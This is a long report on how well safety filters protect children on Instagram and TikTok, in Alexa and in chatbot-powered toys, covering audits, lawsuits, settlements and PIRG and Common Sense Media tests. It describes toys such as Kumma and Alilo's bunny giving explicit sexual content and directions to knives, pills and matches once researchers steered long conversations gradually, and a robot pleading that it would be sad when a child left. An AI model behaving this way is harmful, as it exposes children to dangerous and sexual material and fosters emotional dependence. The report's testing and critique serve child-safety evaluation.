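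The 64% figure gives every announcement equal weight, so a discontinued reminder to take a break counts as much as the controls on messages from strangers. A content filter that is easy to get around can also still block most of what it should. The testers made no claim about how often teenagers see harmful material. Fairplay was campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill that would make platforms responsible for harmful design.

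Meta said the report misrepresented its work on teen safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive, and called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. Meta had fixed one serious fault between the two rounds of testing. In March 2025, four years after Meta had announced an end to this, adults could still message teenagers who did not follow them, but in June and July they no longer could.

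Other platforms have had similar results to Instagram's on this kind of measure. A later test of four platforms, including TikTok and Snapchat, found that 51 of 86 child-safety features were broken, missing or hard to find in the settings, according to its researchers on a Social Science Research Council site.

### What TikTok showed to test accounts

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) measured what the feed delivers to fake accounts with ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. They collected 36,971 videos. The accounts only scrolled in some sessions, while in others they scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again.

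Paying people to label so many videos would have been expensive, so the researchers had native speakers label only 300. They compared four AI models with those labels and used the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label a tenth of the collection. This cost about $50.

Between 35% and 56% of the videos in the search results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, that was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate in ordinary scrolling. In France and Sweden, the age on the account affected what appeared in ordinary scrolling, but search results differed little by age. If the difference in scrolling came from TikTok's protections for minors, those protections did little to keep harmful videos out of search results. Italy had the highest share of harmful videos in ordinary scrolling at every age, reaching 48.6% in the 19-year-old's feed.

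A figure that high for someone who is only scrolling suggests a broad definition of harm, a model that labels too many videos as harmful, or both. The model agreed with the native speakers at a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.60 among the people who labelled children's videos for Papadamou and colleagues. The difference between searching and scrolling is probably more reliable than either rate. The difference between countries is less reliable, since the model may label Italian videos differently from Swedish ones.

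The rise after a search was temporary, which seems at odds with the idea that a single search can lead a teenager to more and more harmful content. Other audits gave the recommender stronger signals of interest. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) describes one in which 40 accounts posed as 13-year-olds. Within five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. Both results could be right, because hours of attention are stronger evidence of interest than one search.

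Meta dismissed a 2024 Wall Street Journal test of Instagram as "an artificial experiment" that did not match how teenagers use the app. The objection applies to most such audits. When the Molly Rose Foundation opened an Instagram account as a 15-year-old girl, it judged 97% of the recommended Reels (Instagram's short videos) likely to be harmful, especially in large amounts. One account cannot represent ordinary teenagers, but it may come closer to representing a teenager who is already depressed and keeps watching posts about depression, who most needs the filter's protection.

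### The March 2026 verdict and Section 230

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman the court identified as KGM, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

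The jury decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It also found that they had acted with malice, which allowed it to add punitive damages (Fortune, 2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's $4.2 million share is trivial for the company, but the verdict could influence how the other cases end.

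Her lawyers focused on design features, such as autoplay, that they said kept her using the apps longer and less deliberately. They did this because Section 230, a part of the Communications Decency Act that survived the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

Section 230 will usually defeat a teenager's claim that posts about self-harm injured her, because the claim would hold Instagram responsible for other people's words. If she argues instead that autoplay and endless scrolling kept her on the app for hours, her complaint is about features that Meta built, and in principle it doesn't matter which videos were playing.

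A feed's design and its content are hard to separate in practice, since scrolling through an endless feed of dull, harmless posts would probably injure no one. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube asked throughout the trial whether the evidence was straying into legally protected areas, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Recommendations are the hardest case, because the company selects the posts but users supply them. *AutoLike* (2025) notes that a US appeals court treated TikTok's recommendation algorithm as the company's own "expressive product". On that view, Section 230 does not cover the algorithm, but the First Amendment's protection of speech may.

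In June 2026 the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December. A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two more teenagers, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap followed on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

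Meta had already reached a much larger settlement in August with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. It admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The states valued the settlement at up to $17.1 billion over ten years, while Meta (2026) valued it at about $18 billion. Roughly 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments.

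If the court approves the deal, users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 am. Only a parent will be able to lift either restriction. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years.

The terms on content are much weaker. Meta agreed to "maintain, review, and improve" its existing measures, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). These now include a default content setting for ages 13 and over, loosely based on film ratings. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but it estimates that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences, as quoted by Fairplay. The term most relevant to a case like Molly Russell's provides a feed without personalised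 recommendations, but teenagers have to choose it themselves unless a parent requires it.

Suing over design was a sensible way around Section 230, and it seems to have shaped what the states won. Meta has to make far greater changes to when and how long teenagers use its apps than to what the apps recommend. The privacy group EPIC says the states also relied heavily on Meta's internal research. That reliance gives other companies a reason to do less internal research.

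### Do feeds harm teenagers on average?

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers, and the lawsuits have not settled the question. According to Scientific American, some studies find an addictive effect comparable to gambling, with young people especially vulnerable, while others find that moderate users have higher overall well-being than non-users. The second finding is a correlation, and teenagers who use no social media may be unusual in other ways.

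Some of the best evidence for harm comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 of a standard deviation at the colleges with access. The staggered opening makes it easier to argue that Facebook was the cause, but the users were college students, and the site didn't yet have today's feeds of recommended video.

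Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). They found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Their measure covered digital technology in general, so it did not separate recommended posts about self-harm from television, games or messages from friends.

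A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few teenagers. If 2% of teenagers lost one standard deviation of well-being and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The coroner and the Los Angeles jury each had to decide what had happened to one girl, so a small average effect would not make either of them wrong. It would, however, count against the claim that social media has caused a general decline in teenagers' mental health.

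Better evidence would link what individual teenagers saw to how they were doing before and afterwards. Meta has agreed to share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, and those users may not be the ones most at risk.

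## Alexa: web answers and third-party apps spoken to children

Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, usually gives one spoken answer to each request. A child hears only the answer that Amazon's software picked, without the other results and linked pages that a search on a screen would offer. Anyone in the room can ask, and an ordinary Echo does not reliably distinguish an adult's voice from a four-year-old's.

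### How Alexa chose an answer

Before Amazon launched a generative AI version in 2025, Alexa first turned a spoken request into text. It then matched the text to an "intent", the action the user seemed to want, and picked out the details needed for that action, as the Amazon engineers Kumar, Tucker and colleagues explained in *Just ASK* (2017). In a request for a song, for example, the intent is to play music and the detail is the title.

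The answer could then come from several places. Some replies were ready-made, and the old software was designed to fetch them from a database, according to Fortune (2025). Other requests went to a skill, a voice app made by an outside developer, and the developer's server sent back text for Alexa to read aloud. If Alexa had no answer, it could search the web and read out a passage. Amazon also let customers write and rate answers to open questions. Some of those answers were wrong or contained company marketing, according to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*.

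Each step can fail while the others work. A video that spread in December 2016 showed a toddler asking an Echo Dot to play "Digger, Digger". Alexa asked whether he wanted "a station for porn" and continued with other explicit terms until adults shouted at it to stop. The video had more than 7 million views within about a week, according to *Boy requests song from Amazon Alexa, but gets porn instead*. The speech recognition most likely got the toddler's words wrong, but that is an inference from the video, and Consumerist's *Alexa Has Very Explicit Response To Toddler’s Seemingly Innocent Song Request* (2016) acknowledged that adults might have set it up.

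A speech-recognition error would explain why Alexa didn't play the boy's song, but not why it spoke a reply containing words that even a crude blocklist could have stopped. Amazon fixed the problem and apologised to the family, according to the *Statement by Dawn Hawkins, Executive Director of NCOSE*, a group that campaigns against pornography.

### The penny challenge

In December 2021 a 10-year-old girl in the US asked her family's Echo for a challenge. She had been doing physical challenges set by a gym teacher on YouTube and wanted another. Alexa said it had found something on the web, then told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause a shock or start a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and stopped her.

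Alexa credited the answer to Our Community Now, a local news site in Colorado that had published an article in January 2020 about a dare circulating on TikTok. The headline began "Watch Out, Parents", according to Arab News, and the article called the dare "stupid" and "disturbing". Two sentences after the one Alexa read out, the article warned, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" (quoted in Her.ie, 2021).

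Research from Amazon's Alexa group suggests how the warning got lost. *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) describes the standard way to answer a question from the web. The software retrieves pages that seem relevant, ranks their text and splits it into sentences, and selects one sentence as the answer. *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget* (Han, Soldaini and Moschitti, 2021) reports that traditional models score each sentence against the question separately and ignore the rest of the page. This method is used for speed, because the models can score sentences from hundreds of documents at once.

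The girl had asked for a challenge. Alexa chose a sentence that began "The challenge is simple" and gave complete instructions, so it would score well as an answer. The warning "Do NOT attempt this" would score badly because it does not name a challenge. Neither paper identifies the software running in customers' homes that December, but Alexa's answer was exactly one sentence of the article, which fits this design.

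Han and colleagues were already working on giving the model more context. When they added neighbouring sentences and related ones from elsewhere on the page, the share of questions for which the model ranked a correct sentence first rose from 59.6% to 66.1% on one public dataset, and the model took only about 6% longer. This might not have helped the girl, however, because the neighbouring sentences were the ones immediately before and after the candidate, and the warning was two sentences away. The model might still have picked up the warning as a related sentence, but its training rewarded correct answers, and the instructions correctly described a challenge. The model would also still have returned only one sentence, so even if it had taken the warning into account, Alexa would not have read the warning out.

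Amazon said that it "took swift action to fix" the error once it knew about it, and promised steps to help prevent similar errors. HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Shockingly Issues Potentially Lethal Challenge To A 10-Year-Old* noted that Amazon had not said what it changed. When XDA Developers tried the same request for *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play*, Alexa gave a generic error message. The visible part of the fix was a blocklist entry for one request, much like YouTube's removal of the videos that advocates had named in 2015.

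Nearly three years later, Alexa was still reading out sentences without the text that contradicted them. *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (Full Fact, 2024) describes two rounds of tests by the British fact-checking charity. In one answer, Alexa cited Full Fact as its source for the claim that an American research station had generated the recent Northern Lights. Full Fact had published that claim to debunk it. Amazon corrected the first set of answers, but a week later different questions produced new errors of the same type. The company said its systems had pulled the answers "out of context".

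These questions did not come from children, and Alexa answered many others correctly, but its errors show that the 2021 problem was not limited to one article. These errors were also easier to avoid. Full Fact labels the claim and the verdict on its pages with a standard code meant for search engines and social media companies, so Amazon did not need software that could understand a sarcastic aside in brackets.

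### Testing the skills made for children

Skills are easier to check in advance than web answers. Amazon's store had a separate category for children, with stricter content rules and a review before publication, which made it something like an allowlist.

*SkillBot* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this worked. Its program took sample phrases from each skill's store page and typed them into Amazon's tool for developers. If the skill asked a yes-or-no question, the program answered yes on one run and no on another. It answered open questions from a prepared list, and after a joke or a fact it asked for more. This produced 31,966 conversations with 3,434 children's skills. The researchers also tried 100 skills by hand on an Echo Dot, and 99 behaved much the same as they had with the program.

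Two commercial moderation services then screened the conversations for bad language. Four researchers reviewed every skill that the services flagged, and counted it as inappropriate if at least three of them agreed. To find requests for personal information, the team searched for questions containing words such as "name", "age" and "address", then checked the results by hand.

| | Inappropriate language | Requests for personal information |
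|---|---|---|
| Skills flagged by software | 33 | 22 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 8 | 20 |
| Unflagged skills checked by hand | 100 | 100 |
| Missed items found in that check | 0 | 0 |

One of the eight skills told children how long a pig's orgasm lasts. Another told them they were ugly enough to "scare the crap out of the toilet". About three-quarters of the language flags were false positives, set off by words such as "facial".

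Eight skills out of 3,434 is 0.23%, so most of the children's catalogue was probably free of swearing and sexual jokes. The check of 100 random unflagged skills found no inappropriate ones, but a sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty even if 3% of the unflagged skills were inappropriate. The check therefore doesn't rule out roughly 100 missed skills, though the true number may well be close to zero.

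SkillBot could not read audio clips, so it stopped whenever a skill played one. The researchers considered this a minor gap because few skills played them. The moderation services left a larger gap because they flagged expletives. The instructions for the penny challenge contain none, so a skill that read them out would probably have passed. Like YouTube's 0.005% figure for disturbing videos, the count doesn't measure how often children encounter the bad items.

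In the study, only seven of the 28 skills with either problem revealed it in their first reply, and two revealed it only at the eleventh step of a conversation, so a reviewer who tried one or two phrases would have missed many of them. A developer can also change a skill's text on the server after Amazon has approved the skill. Web filters that approved a site and seldom checked it again had the same weakness.

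A child could also open a skill outside the children's category by accident. Le and colleagues found 581 phrases that appeared as suggested commands on the store pages of both children's skills and other skills. "Start human body quiz", for example, was listed for both a children's quiz and a general game marked as having mature content. When they tried the 581 phrases, 157 (27%) opened a skill that was not for children instead of a children's one.

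Amazon had deliberately allowed overlapping names. According to Kumar and colleagues, it did not want early developers to claim all the good names, and it expected users to choose between skills with the same name when enabling one. But Amazon later let Alexa pick a skill for a request that named none, and enable it automatically, which could remove that choice. The danger to a child was still modest on average. In a sample of 1,073 skills outside the children's category, the researchers confirmed inappropriate content in four.

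Parents could prevent these mix-ups by turning on Amazon's children's mode, then called FreeTime, which by default allowed only children's skills. An ordinary Echo came with the mode off. In the researchers' survey of 232 American parents with an Echo and a child under 13, 92% said their children used the device, but only 27 parents owned the Kids Edition, which came with the mode on. About three-quarters of the parents knew that Alexa had parental controls, and fewer than a third of those used them. The parents came from a paid online panel and mostly described themselves as good with technology, so other families may have used the controls even less.

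In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of violating COPPA by keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The case did not cover what Alexa said to children, but the FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children's speech. Stricter privacy rules may therefore make some recognition errors harder to fix.

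### Kurian's "empathy gap"

Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher at the University of Cambridge, used the penny challenge as a leading example in *"No, Alexa, no!"* (2024), which also discusses Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. The title is what Livdahl shouted at the speaker. Kurian argues that conversational AI has an "empathy gap". An LLM can produce friendly, fluent language from statistical patterns without understanding the child it is talking to, or noticing when the child is confused, frightened or in danger. Children are more likely than adults to treat such a system as a person and to trust or confide in it, so a friendly voice encourages them to rely on a system that may respond badly when they need help.

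The article proposes a framework of 28 questions for teachers, parents, developers, researchers and policymakers to ask about an AI product. The questions include how well it interprets children's speech, whether it has content filters and monitoring, and whether it encourages a child to take a sensitive problem to a trusted adult. Kurian wants developers to work through such questions before launch, with help from children and child-safety specialists, instead of waiting for an incident.

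The penny challenge does not fit the argument very well. The Alexa of 2021 appears to have copied a sentence from a news site rather than composed a reply with an LLM, and an adult making the same request could have received the same answer. The software failed to account for a warning on the page, an error it could have avoided without a better understanding of children. Kurian's account better explains why the answer was more dangerous for a child, since most adults know what happens when a coin touches live prongs.

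The framework could have prompted someone at Amazon to test "Tell me a challenge" before a child said it, since it is an obvious request for a 10-year-old to make. But the framework's questions do not set an acceptable error rate, so two companies could give the same encouraging answers about their content filters even if one filter missed ten times as much as the other.

### The generative Alexa and the Texas incident

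Amazon announced Alexa+, the generative version, in February 2025. Its children's mode, which parents turn on by creating a child profile, adds guardrails to the general ones and may direct a child who raises a sensitive topic to a trusted adult, as Kurian recommends. When a reviewer asked the children's version who Adolf Hitler was, it gave a simplified answer that began by describing a person who lived "a long time ago in Germany", according to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. Alexa+ can fit a generated answer to the listener's age, which isn't possible with a sentence copied from a news site.

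In March 2026 a Texas mother, Christine Hosterman, told a local television station about a new type of failure. Her four-year-old daughter had asked Alexa for a silly story, then started telling her own story about a princess. According to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026), Alexa interrupted to say that it would "love to see what you're wearing". The girl said she had a skirt on, and Alexa asked to see it. Hosterman felt that the device was sexualising her child, and removed it from the house.

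Amazon said that Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to start Show and Tell, a feature that describes what the device's camera sees. Because the girl was using a child profile, a safeguard blocked the feature and the camera never turned on. A technology commentator interviewed for the story suspected that a human predator had taken over the conversation. Amazon replied that its employees could not insert themselves into conversations, and that all the technical evidence pointed to a "feature misfire".

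Amazon's explanation seems much more likely. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas Mom Ditches All Her Alexa Devices*, Alexa then said that the experience "isn't quite ready for kids yet", which fits a message from a blocked feature far better than a remark by an intruder. Hosterman also said that the transcript had changed when she turned the device back on. Amazon replied that transcripts may update automatically as a conversation is finalised, and that staff cannot edit them.

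If Amazon is right, the child profile blocked the camera but did not stop Alexa from speaking the feature's introduction first. "I'd love to see what you're wearing" is unremarkable when said to an adult who wants an opinion on an outfit, and a filter for explicit words would not catch it. It was alarming here because the listener was a child, which the system already had on record. Hosterman also said that Alexa had recognised her daughter as a child and still asked the question.

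Amazon changed the feature so that, on a child profile, Alexa says only that Show and Tell is unavailable. The age check now comes before the speech, as it should have from the start. Amazon did not say in its statement whether it had looked for the same mistake in other features it blocks for children.

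## Talking toys before and after language models

Like Amazon, toymakers switched from stored speech to speech generated by a model. Hello Barbie, a Mattel doll from 2015, and Kumma, a teddy bear that the company FoloToy ships from China, both talked with children over an internet connection. Complaints about Hello Barbie concerned hacking and privacy, while those about Kumma concerned what the bear said.

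### Scripted toys and their security failures

To talk to Hello Barbie, a child held down the doll's belt buckle. The doll recorded the child's voice and sent it over Wi-Fi to company servers, where software analysed the recording and chose the most relevant reply from thousands of prewritten lines. The doll could also bring up details from a conversation weeks later, as Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report of the US consumer group PIRG.

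The doll could only say lines that someone had written, so its database worked as an allowlist. The software could still pick the wrong line, such as a cheerful question about holidays just after a child had mentioned a death. But one person could check the whole script, since reading 10,000 lines aloud at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. Nobody can check everything an LLM might say. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word strings, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to read.

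My Friend Cayla, a doll from Genesis Toys, connected by Bluetooth to a phone app that could answer factual questions from the internet. The app used a list of forbidden words to keep the answers clean. In early 2015 Ken Munro, a British security researcher, altered the app's data and made the doll swear. The Bluetooth link was a worse weakness, because the doll accepted connections without a PIN or password. A stranger standing near the house could listen through the doll's microphone and talk to the child through its speaker. Neither a script nor a list of forbidden words could prevent this, because the stranger's voice bypassed the software that chose the doll's replies.

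In February 2017 Germany's telecoms regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned the Cayla doll as a concealed surveillance device and told parents to destroy it. The agency relied on a law against transmitters disguised as everyday objects, so the ban didn't depend on anything the doll said.

CloudPets, a line of stuffed animals from Spiral Toys, let parents and children exchange recorded messages through a phone app but did not hold conversations. In February 2017, the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the company had left a customer database on the internet without a password, exposing the details of more than 800,000 accounts and giving access to about two million voice recordings. Other researchers showed that anyone within Bluetooth range could load their own message onto a toy. Amazon, Walmart and Target stopped selling CloudPets in June 2018, more than a year after the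 leak became public. Mattel also withdrew Hello Barbie after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

The scripts seem to have worked fairly well, since the best-known complaints about these toys concern eavesdropping and leaks. The Norwegian Consumer Council did object, however, to commercial content in Cayla's stock phrases, which praised Disney films. A person had presumably approved those lines, so the dispute was about policy rather than a filter error.

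### How a toy with a language model produces a reply

The microphone in a toy built on an LLM picks up the child's voice. Some toys record only while the child holds a button, others wait for a wake word, and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of the same name, listens whenever it is on. Software then turns the recording into text. The toymaker's system adds instructions, for example to speak as a friendly bear to a five-year-old, and usually some of the earlier conversation. It sends all of this to a general-purpose model, often owned by another company. The model generates a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

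Filtering can happen at several of these steps. The model's maker trains it to refuse some requests, although mostly with adult users in mind. The toymaker can instruct the model to avoid certain subjects or to refer the child to a parent. A separate classifier can check the child's words before they reach the model, or the reply before the toy speaks it. The toymaker can also limit how much of the conversation the model receives.

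Hello Barbie could say only what its writers had scripted. None of these controls limits a toy that strictly. A model usually follows its instructions but may not, and a classifier depends on a threshold, as the web filters of 2002 did. But an LLM lets the toy answer questions that no writer foresaw, which is the main reason to use one.

A speech-recognition error can also make a device respond to something the user never said. When PIRG's researchers said "Hey Miko" to the Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, it sometimes heard "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. One researcher asked it to dance and got an explanation of how players celebrate in the game. The mistake was harmless because the robot never described the game's violence. An Echo Dot may have similarly misheard a toddler's request for "Digger, Digger" in 2016.

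A toymaker does not always control which model its toy uses. FoloToy's Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose other models on a web page. Instructions that keep one model's answers suitable for children may work less well on another, so FoloToy would have had to test them on every model it offered.

OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use its models, while its usage policies required companies that build on them to "keep minors safe". This left much of the filtering to the toymaker. OpenAI also said that it monitored for violations and gave these companies some tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers used the tools or were required to.

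### PIRG's test of 2025

PIRG bought four toys for its November 2025 report. One of them, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to work, so the researchers fully tested only Grok, Miko 3 and Kumma. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and how to use some of them. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and during longer ones lasting ten minutes to an hour. If a toy had an age setting, they set it to five.

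| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised ages | 3 to 12 | 5 to 10 | None given |
| Dangerous items it helped to locate | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Mature topics in short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature topics in long chats | Kept its limits | Remembered too little for a long chat | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

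Kumma often gave a warning along with the dangerous information. When asked about knives, it listed places in a kitchen where they might be, then advised the child to ask an adult for help. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it said that matches were for grown-ups but explained step by step how to light one. Unlike Alexa, which had read out the penny challenge without the article's warning, Kumma did include warnings, but a four-year-old who wants a match may not pay much attention to them.

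The longer conversations went much worse. In one, a researcher talked with Kumma about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date, then introduced a single sexual term. Kumma explained the term, listed variations and asked which the researcher would like to explore. In others, some as long as an hour, it gave explicit sexual information and raised subjects the researcher had not mentioned.

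Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask these questions in the same way. They also noted that the toys' answers varied between attempts, so their results are a sample. The test therefore can't show how often a child with a Kumma would hear something explicit. It does show that a persistent adult could get explicit answers from the bear, and that the bear could go further into the subject with little prompting.

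Long conversations are difficult for a language model because it generates each reply as a continuation of everything before it. After half an hour, the toymaker's instructions may be a few sentences among thousands of words, and the latest exchanges strongly influence the next reply. A user who approaches a forbidden subject gradually may never make a request that looks very different from the previous one. In August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

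A classifier that reads each reply on its own should not have this problem, because it would judge an explicit sentence the same way in the fortieth minute of a conversation as in the first. Kumma's replies contained sexual terms that even simple software could have recognised, so FoloToy either had no such check or had one that worked badly. Unlike some of its competitors, the company did not advertise strong guardrails on its website.

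Miko 3 avoided the problem more simply, by treating nearly every request as the start of a new conversation. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, it could not tell him. A separate chat mode retained such details for a few exchanges. Limited memory leaves little time for a conversation to drift, but it also makes the robot a less engaging companion. A company that sells a toy as a child's best friend therefore has an obvious reason to improve the toy's memory.

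Grok did well in PIRG's tests, but a New York Times reporter's friend pressed another Curio toy harder and got it to say where to find guns and other dangerous items. Curio promised parents in its app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". Grok still talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, though it refused to give the researcher's imaginary warrior a weapon.

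All three toys also answered questions about religion, usually by saying that people believe different things. Many parents would not object to that answer, but others would want to discuss religion with their children themselves.

### What Common Sense Media's 27% measures

Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem soon afterwards. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys as a category "Unacceptable". The organisation advised families not to give them to children aged five or under and to be very careful about giving them to children aged six to twelve.

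Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions in some sessions and played freely in others. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including material about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, unsafe role-play and replies with poor personal boundaries. The researchers attributed such failures to companies training a model on adult material and adding protections for children later.

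In Common Sense Media's assessment, 27% of the outputs were unsuitable, but the tests used prepared questions about sensitive subjects, which produce bad answers much more often than ordinary play does. At that rate, a child who heard 40 replies a day at home would hear about 11 unsuitable ones. In the organisation's national poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation took its test results as a sign that the actual rate was much higher.

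The two percentages don't contradict each other, because one is a share of replies and the other a share of families. The poll probably misses a good deal, since a third of the parents were unsure whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate, and a parent in another room can't hear the toy. But the 27% doesn't measure what the parents missed. A random sample of real conversations would give a better estimate. The companies that store transcripts could draw one, although parents would have good reasons to object to outsiders reading the transcripts.

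The organisation objected to more than bad answers. It thought the toys encouraged young children to become attached to something that seems to care about them, and that children aged five and under can't reliably distinguish AI from a person. PIRG had seen some of this in Miko 3. When a researcher said it was time to leave, the robot sometimes said it would be sad, or offered to come along. A filter for sex and violence would allow both replies, which would be unremarkable from a human friend.

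### Kumma's repair and Alilo's second failure

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings on Kumma, for violating OpenAI's policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale, and there were early signs that FoloToy had improved it.

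That same month, PIRG reported that another toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, had given sexually explicit answers. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". OpenAI said it was investigating Alilo, including whether the company was using its models. A model maker can cut off a toymaker that breaks its rules only if it knows the toymaker is using its models, and a toymaker may get access through another company.

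PIRG tested toys again for its 2026 report, this time seven (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

| Toy | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Explicit sexual content; directions to dangerous items | Ended inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo's bunny | Explicit sexual content | Explicit sexual content; directions to dangerous items |
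| GoLabs' AI Panda | Not in PIRG's tests | Explicit sexual content; directions to dangerous items |

The filters on the bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on, the same flaw Kumma had in 2025. Alilo advertises the bunny for children as young as three. PIRG wrote, "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," and said the bunny's guardrails "eventually" broke down. That wording suggests the fix worked in short conversations, which are also the easiest for a company to test.

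Kumma's repair had lasted about a year. FoloToy had lost access to the supplier of its default model and had taken its product off sale, so it had a strong reason to fix the fault properly. Alilo promised a review, but its bunny was still giving explicit answers a year later. This comparison is consistent with the idea that repairs last when a supplier or regulator can stop a product from being sold, but it involves only two companies, which may also have differed in skill or money. FoloToy may also have moved to a newer model that would have behaved better without any extra effort.

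A clean retest is also weaker evidence than a failed one, since ten long conversations without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26%. FoloToy knew roughly what PIRG would ask, and a company can prepare for published questions without making its toy safer on other subjects. A stronger retest would add new questions and try every model the owner can select.

Repairing Kumma did not protect children with other toys. The $120 panda had the fault that had made headlines a year earlier. According to Murray and colleagues, more than 1,500 companies were already making AI toys in China in 2025. At seven toys a year, PIRG would need more than two centuries to test one from each company, though many of them may never sell in the United States.

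NBC News found another failure that month in the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat whose maker promised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that it gave graphic descriptions of historical atrocities, including sexual violence. The answers might have been acceptable to an adult reading about the same events. The model seems to have answered as it would for an ordinary user, without enough regard for the age on the packaging. Hello Barbie's lines were scripted, so it could not have given such answers unless a Mattel writer had written them.

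Miko 3 did better than in the previous round. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that PIRG's researchers found it less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, and that parents could switch the chatbot off entirely. But some of the problems of Cayla's generation remained in other toys. Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet pet also took photographs of a researcher while a mode meant to prevent this was active.

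### California's pause on sales

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 867, which pauses the manufacture and sale of certain toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 for four years, starting January 1, 2027. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced the bill, said it would give the state time to get protections right. New York followed on November 24 with a five-year pause on similar toys for children 12 and under, starting February 22, 2027.

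A pause on a whole category treats toys that fail badly the same as toys that do well. Miko told Giella that its robot beat leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety tests, and that PIRG had said the robot had the most consistent guardrails. The company's tests are hard to assess without the questions, but PIRG had no reason to favor the product. The pause also gives Kumma's manufacturer no credit for apparently fixing its bear. If companies cannot sell even a toy that performs well, they have less reason to improve their filters for the California market before 2031.

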